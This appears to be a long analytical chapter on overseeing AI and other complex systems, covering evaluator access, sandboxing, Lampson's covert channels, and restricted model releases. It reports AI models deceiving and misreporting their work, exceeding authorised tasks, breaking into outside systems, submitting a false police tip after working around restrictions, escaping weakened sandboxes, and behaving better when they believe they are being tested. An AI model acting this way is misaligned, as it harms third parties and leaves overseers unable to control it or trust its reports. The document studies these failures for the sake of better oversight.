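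People can oversee a system they do not fully understand if its errors are visible, they have enough time to act, and stopping it does little harm. CrowdStrike's new procedure for releasing detection rules meets all three conditions, because a crashing computer is hard to miss and the company can withdraw a rule after trying it on a few machines. The 737 MAX met none of them, and Boeing assumed that pilots would diagnose an unfamiliar fault within seconds, in the air.

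Bainbridge's recommendations fit this reply. Automatic systems should fail obviously, and should not hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If a process can be left alone for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge advised against building the plant if no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Operators are therefore most useful when a failure develops slowly and stopping requires judgement, which is true of only some of the systems people now ask them to oversee.

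### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed faulty intelligence, old satellite images and heavy dependence on AI, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

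The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images had long shown walls, separate entrances and a playground, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). An analyst noted some of these changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

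American planners were using the Maven Smart System, a program made by the data company Palantir that combines images and other intelligence to help them choose targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. Both statements could be true, in which case staff were relying on Maven for a check that nobody was making. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets, according to one of Bloomberg's sources.

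The American commander in the region said people kept the final authority over what to attack. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a person made the final decision. But that person may have had little opportunity to question the target. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people presumably worked in parallel and so had longer than that for each target, but officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. They also mentioned cuts to the staff responsible for protecting civilians.

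The Pentagon has not published its findings. The claim that staff relied too heavily on AI therefore rests on unnamed officials, and nothing published establishes that Maven chose the target by itself. A wrong database entry and a rushed schedule could have led to the same strike without AI. Whatever Maven's role, the conditions for effective oversight were missing. Planners could not detect the error from the record they used, they had little time to look elsewhere, and nobody could undo the strike.

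### What outside inspectors can see

An outside inspector usually has more time than an operator but depends on the developer for access. Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, but it buys some of its expertise from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much a developer can choose to reveal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR looked for signs that agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that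 agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down, and it expected this to change within months.

METR disclosed that any company could have dropped out without the public finding out, at any point before approving the use of its private information. Companies could redact such information, and METR mentioned the redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to the assessment. It acknowledged that the need for good relations with the companies had influenced these choices.

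Closer access does help people find faults. According to METR (2026), a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI later in the year, with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also found several. People with access only to the public model could not have looked for these.

Inspectors who are given access may still have to discover for themselves what is missing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Real transcripts are especially valuable because models increasingly recognise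 tests, so inspectors can infer less from good behaviour in a test.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk staff. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the designs of its models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Newer evaluators get less access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, sees material on a narrow topic and needs approval to publish.

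Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but doubted that six people could audit a company of that size. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The six will have to read an enormous number of documents while also designing their own tests. Like the reviewer with 10,000 outputs, they will have to decide what to leave unread.

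### Who pays the inspectors

METR is funded mainly by donations, and in August 2026 it reported that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it free use of their models for its research. This policy removes the most direct conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies to give it access.

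The companies have used that leverage. Two people told Reuters that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both companies had recently endorsed editorial independence, but they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to their rivals. Anthropic said this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are normal in business, but information about how a model works can be both a trade secret and evidence of a danger.

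More than 200 researchers have signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, including control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. President Donald Trump and AI executives signed an accord in September promising independent evaluation, but they did not specify how it should work.

Governments could make the arrangement more formal by licensing verification bodies, an idea related to Ball's proposal that private organisations check developers' safety claims. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, describes how this would work. The government sets safety goals, such as a limit on some kind of harm, and licenses private organisations to verify that AI systems meet them. Developers who volunteer for verification gain a better reputation and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. The government does not need to employ all the experts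 itself, and can revoke the licence of a verifier that does poor work.

Stout is sceptical because the developers would pay the verifiers, much as banks paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that soon lost much of their value. Verifiers would also need legal authority to demand information and withdraw certificates, so a scheme that starts as an alternative to regulation would need a good deal of it. Stout would rather have rules aimed at the few dangerous abilities, because certifying a whole system is an indirect way to prevent their misuse. That objection is weaker for complexity risk, because nobody knows beforehand which ability or connection will cause the trouble.

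Aircraft manufacturers have long paid the engineers who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and the arrangement became more dangerous when Boeing also gained the power to choose them. To make software verifiers more independent, a regulator could assign one to each developer and pay for the work out of a levy on the whole industry. The verifier would then not rely on the developer for its appointment or pay, though it would still need the developer's staff to explain the system.

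### Two decisions at OpenAI

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with anyone. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* notes that the model had improved in other ways, including being less likely to give up on hard tasks.

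This is good evidence that a company's own overseers can stop a product with real commercial value. Conditions were favourable, since the tests had revealed the problem and withdrawing a model is much cheaper before release than after. But the public knows of the decision only from OpenAI and press reports, and outsiders cannot tell how often a model with similar results has passed.

Less than two weeks later, on 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical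 contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and reported being told, but not in writing, that the reason was the manner of communicating with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models and suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR examine the incident. Some of the three researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an app that OpenAI had not approved for this purpose. OpenAI says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to the press, and all three researchers deny sharing secrets with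 outsiders. Wang, however, reported being dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email, using access that Wang had asked the company to remove.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle who is right. A company has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks. OpenAI did not cut off outside evaluators afterwards, and later that month it announced the results of the exercise in which METR and Redwood had attacked its monitoring. But the dismissals may affect oversight even if they were justified. Inspectors who do not know a company's systems rely on its staff to tell them which records exist and what is missing from them. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns about safety.

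Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how their staff may communicate with auditors. Employees would then know in advance which subjects and channels were permitted, and a company that dismissed someone for breaking a rule could point to that rule.

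## What does isolating a program prevent, and what does isolation cost?

Isolation limits the damage from errors even when nobody notices them, whereas a reviewer can stop an error only after noticing it. If a hospital's booking agent has no connection to the radiotherapy machines, no fault in the agent can change a dose. Unlike limits on who may use a program, isolation restrains the program no matter who is using it. Its main drawback is that cutting a program off from things it could damage usually also cuts it off from useful work.

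### From an air gap to a spending limit

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, in which the program runs on a computer with no network connection. This prevents faults from spreading over a network to or from that computer. A Windows machine with no network connection would not have crashed on 19 July 2024, because CrowdStrike's faulty update could not have reached it, but it would also have missed all the good updates. People still have to carry data in and out, usually on portable drives, which is probably how the Stuxnet worm entered Iran's uranium plant at Natanz. An air gap also doesn't prevent a program from causing harm through equipment attached directly to the computer, as happened when the Therac-25 overdosed patients without any network being involved.

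A sandbox is a looser form of isolation. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) defines it as an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. The agent runs on an ordinary computer, but other software controls its access to everything else. This keeps errors inside the sandbox. If the agent deletes every file it can find, it deletes only the copies it was given, and an engineer can start again with a fresh sandbox. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, limits file access and network access separately. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) explains that the surrounding system enforces both limits, so they do not depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic warns developers in its documentation that a model's behaviour is not a security control.

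Under least privilege, a program may connect to other systems but has only the permissions its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic account. The booking agent needs to read scan requests and write to the scanners' calendar. It doesn't need to edit medical records or send email, so without those permissions a confused agent can make a bad booking but cannot erase an allergy warning. But permissions are often broader than the task. According to Exame, permission to connect to a website covers anything the agent can do there, including things its owner never intended. Least privilege also cannot prevent harm done with the permissions a task requires. The booking agent delayed a cancer patient's scan using only its permission to change bookings.

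The loosest form of isolation is a limit on speed or spending, which stops one error from repeating thousands of times. If a program may take r actions an hour, and people need t hours to notice a fault and stop it, the fault can cause at most r × t bad actions. A limit on total actions or spending contains the damage even if nobody notices the fault. If Knight Capital's software had traded at a tenth of the speed, the firm would have lost roughly $46 million in 45 minutes instead of more than $460 million, assuming that losses were proportional to the number of trades. These limits don't help when a single action does the harm.

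### Adding slack without understanding the program

All these measures loosen tight coupling by adding slack. An engineer can add slack without knowing how the program works or how it will fail, but must know which outside systems need protection. Nobody would have needed to know about the missing 21st value to contain the CrowdStrike fault. If the delivery system had sent each update to only 1,000 machines in the first two hours, and CrowdStrike had withdrawn the faulty update as quickly as it did, the fault would have disabled about 1,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

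Least privilege also reduces interactive complexity. If each of 20 programs can act on all the others, there are 20 × 19 = 380 direct links through which a fault could pass. If each can act on only two others, there are 40, few enough for an engineer to review one by one. Faults can still travel along a chain of permitted links, so the number of possible accidents falls by a smaller proportion than the number of direct links.

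Isolation is particularly useful for trained models because their makers cannot inspect them line by line. But the barrier is also made of software and settings, which engineers can get wrong.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, considered a customer who runs someone else's program and wants to be sure it does not secretly pass the customer's data to the program's owner. He observed that a customer who gets wrong answers at least has evidence of the fault, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

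The simplest way to isolate a program is to forbid it to call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson found this "quite impractical", because programs need the operating system for ordinary things such as storage. But each of these services is a possible channel for information. Some channels are legitimate, such as the bill that the program's owner has to receive. Others are covert, meaning nobody intended them for communication. For example, a program can signal to another program by changing how busy the computer is.

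Lampson proposed that any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. The customer would determine what went into the legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Because enforcement could take substantial resources, a customer might prefer to accept a leak but limit its size. For instance, a standard form for bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson thought confinement was possible in principle, but doubted there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

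Lampson's definition allows the program to send information to the customer who called it. This is harmless if the worry is a leak, since the data belongs to the customer, but it is the main route to harm if the program's answers may be wrong or dangerous. If the hospital ran its booking agent on a computer with no network and a clerk typed its printed schedule into the calendar, the cancer patient's scan would still be four months late. A program that returns useful output is never wholly confined, because its output is useful only if it affects what somebody does.

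Restricting the form of a program's output removes some dangers. A choice among k equally likely options carries log₂ k bits of information, so choosing one of 500 appointment slots carries about nine bits, while a page of free text carries thousands. A program that can only name a slot cannot send a clerk a persuasive argument or harmful code, though it can still name the wrong slot.

### Biosafety levels

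Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have used graded isolation for decades. American guidance sets four biosafety levels.

| Level | Typical hazard | Example | Main containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rarely causes disease in healthy adults | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, hand washing |
| 2 | Moderate disease | *Salmonella* | Limited access; cabinets for work that could splash or spray |
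| 3 | Serious or fatal disease through inhalation | Tuberculosis bacteria | Inward airflow, two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Often fatal, usually with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, a separate zone |

The containment level depends on the planned work as well as the microbe. Growing large quantities of the microbe or doing anything that sprays it into the air may require stricter containment than testing a patient's sample.

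Some of the best-known laboratory accidents happened because material had to leave containment. In 2004, researchers in Beijing caught SARS from virus that colleagues had treated with chemicals and wrongly believed to be dead. Nine people fell ill and one died. In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made a similar mistake with anthrax bacteria and sent them to less protected laboratories, potentially exposing dozens of workers, though none fell ill. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright research site in southern England and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators thought it had most likely leaked from old drains, and that lorries had then carried contaminated mud off the site. Countries do not count laboratory accidents consistently, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often containment fails.

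A laboratory cannot work without letting out inactivated samples and waste water, so these resemble Lampson's legitimate channels. One lesson for software developers is to check what crosses the barrier as carefully as the barrier itself. In 2023 Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on biosafety levels.

The comparison fails in several places. Doctors know roughly how dangerous Ebola is from past outbreaks, but a developer has to choose the containment for a new model before learning what it can do. Anthropic said in July 2026, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that it tests each model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". The next update may change what the model can do. A laboratory can also release a vaccine while keeping the virus inside, whereas customers want an AI agent to act in the outside world. Anyone who obtains a model's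 parameters can also make perfect copies. In other ways software is easier to contain, since engineers can pause a program, restore an earlier state and repeat a test thousands of times without infecting anyone.

### Claude on real websites

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its tests had been less isolated than it believed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the earliest case, which dated from January, and the company found it only in August.

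According to Anthropic's July account, the company had kept these tests separate from its own sensitive systems and customer data. That separation protected Anthropic but not the organisations on the other side of the mistaken connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a separate review of recent tests of unreleased models. The review found no case of a model breaking through Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find models using various configuration errors, which suggests that the set-up was weaker than the sandbox software.

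On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a group of incidents more varied than the earlier break-ins in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained restricted data and used an outside server without authorisation. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the impact minimal and the conduct much less serious than the break-ins. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), in most of these cases Claude could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Researchers disagree about whether such conduct shows a goal or an error.

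The best-documented incident happened late on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up example tasks for random web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, falsely stating that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene. The site marked the message as spam, and it never reached investigators.

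The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in detection, so a stricter reporting deadline alone would not have helped much.

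Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote the list tried to foresee harmful actions and missed one, much as legislators do when they list dangerous uses. Least privilege instead means permitting only what the task needs. If the whole purpose was to practise on web pages, saved copies might have been enough. A tool that could read live pages but not send anything to them would also have blocked the tip. Instead, a spam filter outside Anthropic's control stopped it.

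Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Anthropic tested new blocking tools on the reported cases, and they blocked every one. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the next failure may differ from those cases.

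### What isolation costs

O'Rahilly and Kaviani observe that each permission makes an agent more useful but also increases the damage a mistake could do. If the isolated booking agent arranges 300 scans a day and the clerk needs two minutes to enter each one, the typing takes ten hours a day, which may be more work than the agent saves.

Building and maintaining barriers also takes work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security starting in April 2026 and cut off most outbound internet traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Only part of this work was for isolation, since the engineers were improving security more generally.

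Isolation can sometimes save effort. When an agent asks permission for every step, the person approving the requests soon tires and starts approving them without reading them. Exame reports that this is one reason Anthropic uses sandboxes. A sandbox sets a fixed boundary within which the agent can work without asking, so the person has fewer requests to judge. A sandboxed agent may be both safer and more productive than one that needs constant approval.

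The extra work that isolation creates leads to pressure to reconnect the agent. People can see the clerk's ten hours of typing every day, but they can't see an accident that isolation prevented. Somebody will propose linking the agent directly to the calendar, then to the records system to correct obvious mistakes, then to email to tell patients. Each link has a sensible justification. Each month without an accident also makes the next link easier to approve, even if there were no accidents because the agent had so few links.

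Testers face the same pressure, because an isolated program may not encounter the conditions that make it fail. Britain's AI Security Institute used to enable internet access deliberately when testing models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one set of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables access by default. Without internet access, those runs would have harmed nobody, but the institute might also have learned less about how the model behaves on the real internet.

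Real websites change without notice, reject valid requests and contain text that no tester would think of writing. An offline copy leaves much of this out. Models may also act differently in a test. In simulated office scenarios run by Anthropic, a Claude model misbehaved less when it said it was being tested and more when it said the situation was real. A good record in isolation is therefore weak evidence of how a program will behave once connected.

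### Widening the connection in steps

Developers can answer many of these objections by starting with strict isolation and relaxing it as evidence accumulates. The hospital might first run its booking agent on last year's records, with no connection to anything. Next, the agent could read live requests and write proposed bookings to a file that nobody acts on, so staff could compare them with the clerks' decisions. If the results were good, the hospital could let the agent book up to 20 routine scans a day at one clinic, with a clerk able to reverse the bookings.

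By the 3/p rule, it takes about 3,000 bookings without a harmful one to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. This takes ten days while the agent only proposes bookings, at 300 a day, but 150 days at the clinic, at 20 a day. It therefore makes sense to find as many faults as possible while mistakes are still harmless. The count from the proposal stage doesn't simply carry over to the connected agent, because connecting it changes its circumstances. Staff would have to follow each patient as well as each booking, or they could miss another scan postponed five times.

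Barriers can supply evidence as well as protection if engineers record what the barriers block. When an agent tries to send a forbidden form, the attempt reveals a fault, but the form never reaches anyone. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's Siren test uses a related idea, giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes with something outside that would help. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misused what they found much less often than earlier models did. According to Exame, Mythos 5 misused it in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, compared with only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These scenarios were meant to be tempting, so the rates do not predict everyday behaviour. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced reaching outside by up to 96 per cent. These results might justify giving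 a newer model somewhat wider access, but removing the technical barriers would be unwise because some attempts remain.

A developer also has to be able to narrow access again quickly. Fortune reports that OpenAI has introduced monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. An agent limited to 100 actions an hour could take about 50 more in those 30 minutes. That count excludes actions taken before detection, which took 72 days in the Philadelphia case.

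Anthropic could remove internet access from its evaluations in October because doing so mainly hindered its own research. A hospital that no longer employs enough clerks to replace its booking agent could not disconnect the agent without delaying scans.

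## Does restricting who may use a model reduce the danger?

Developers and governments usually restrict access to a program because people can use the same ability to repair a computer system or to break into it. The United States tried restricting encryption software in the 1990s, and American companies and officials have been trying it with AI models since the spring of 2026.

### Export controls on encryption

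Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the American government listed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials argued that strong encryption would help criminals hide their communications from the police. Exporters could usually get permission only for weak versions, typically with a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found one such key in eight days by trying values on about 120 workstations.

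US export rules treated publishing a program online as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. According to SAN (2026), an American news outlet, the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. Bernstein took the government to court, and the judge decided that the First Amendment protects source code as a form of speech. In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a list with far fewer restrictions. In 1999 an appeals panel held that the limits on publishing were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules again before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling.

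Export controls on encryption were hard to enforce because software is easy to copy. Protesters printed the source code of one encryption method on T-shirts. The controls also did unintended damage. In 2015, long after the rules had gone, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers then in use into using them.

Users of a closed AI model send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse them. Developers of encryption programs lacked this control because every user had a copy of the software. The law may also treat the two differently. SAN reports that a growing number of legal experts doubt that a model's parameters count as speech in the way that readable source code does, but no court has decided the question.

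### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company shared the model only with selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

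The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that members of a private chat group began using Mythos on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction. They reportedly used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, though other intruders might have had worse intentions. Anthropic found no sign that the group had compromised its own systems.

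On 9 June Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a new restricted version, but had safeguards that detected risky requests, for example about hacking or biology, and passed them to an older model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

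Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. According to the statement, the company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The statement adds that probably no developer can make such safeguards perfect at present.

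On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that, under the terms, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers, whom officials approved one by one. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

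Developers kept restricting their strongest models after the June orders ended. On 30 September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November Anthropic again released one model in two versions. Anyone may use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in those fields. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor. Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without special approval through a tool that scans their code for flaws. Anthropic at first restricted the whole model to a few organisations, but by November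 it was mostly restricting particular uses.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic meant Glasswing to give defenders a head start, because it expected other companies to build similar models soon. Glasswing's value therefore depends on how much software the defenders repaired.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with the help of an earlier Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks issued more than five times its usual number of repairs in one release. Anthropic's update gave no total for the partners' repairs.

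Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Those results are public and much less encouraging. The May figure for repairs in the table comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found in open-source software | Marked as fixed |
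|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The 217 repairs are only about 0.6 per cent of the findings, but most of those findings were possible flaws that nobody had yet checked. It is fairer to count only the flaws that Anthropic had listed publicly and reported to the software's maintainers. Maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of those, based on figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). That figure may be too low, because Anthropic updates its list infrequently. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work, about twice the number marked as fixed. If maintainers had repaired all 442, the share would still be under 10 per cent.

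People could not check the findings as fast as the model produced them. On 8 October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. That is roughly 1,000 a month since April, so the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years at the same pace. Anthropic has since let maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moves the work to people who are already short of time. Some had asked the company in May to send reports more slowly. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. The other nine were still awaiting a decision.

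Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Their own staff could change the code without first persuading an outside volunteer. The comparison suggests that, for much of the world's software, a shortage of people to make repairs matters more than a shortage of powerful models.

Some security specialists doubt that Mythos, the restricted model, was unusually capable. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to judge. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. The repairs may have come in time, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers.

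Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, gave a more favourable account, telling Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. But Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results, so several months of well-staffed effort had not removed all of Firefox's flaws.

### How long the lead lasts

The head start ends when attackers can use an equally capable model without restrictions. Open-weight models are the most likely source, because a developer cannot control what people do with a downloaded copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks the testers set.

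Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.

The lag is longer for cybersecurity, the main reason for restricting Mythos. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months. Earlier tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the gap has grown since.

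If the best open-weight models took the typical six to seven months to match Mythos Preview, they caught up between early October and early November, and are now about as good at hacking as the model Anthropic withheld in April. They may have needed longer. In an editorial republished by Mint, The Economist expected Chinese laboratories to take more time than usual, because they have fewer chips and because American companies have been making distillation (training a rival model on the outputs of theirs) harder. It still thought these obstacles would delay the laboratories by "months, or a year at most".

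Many people who download the largest open-weight models lack the hardware to run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report in which the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top model on a general index, and a model small enough for one graphics processor scored 23 points below it. Limited hardware is a bigger obstacle for an amateur than for a government or a well-funded gang, which can rent what it needs.

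These leads are short compared with the time repairs take. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. The general lead of 93 days covers about one such period, and the cybersecurity lead covers about two. Users also have to install the repair, and an attacker who reads it can work out what the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM 5.3, a later open-weight model, turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six Firefox releases.

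### Are a few months worth having?

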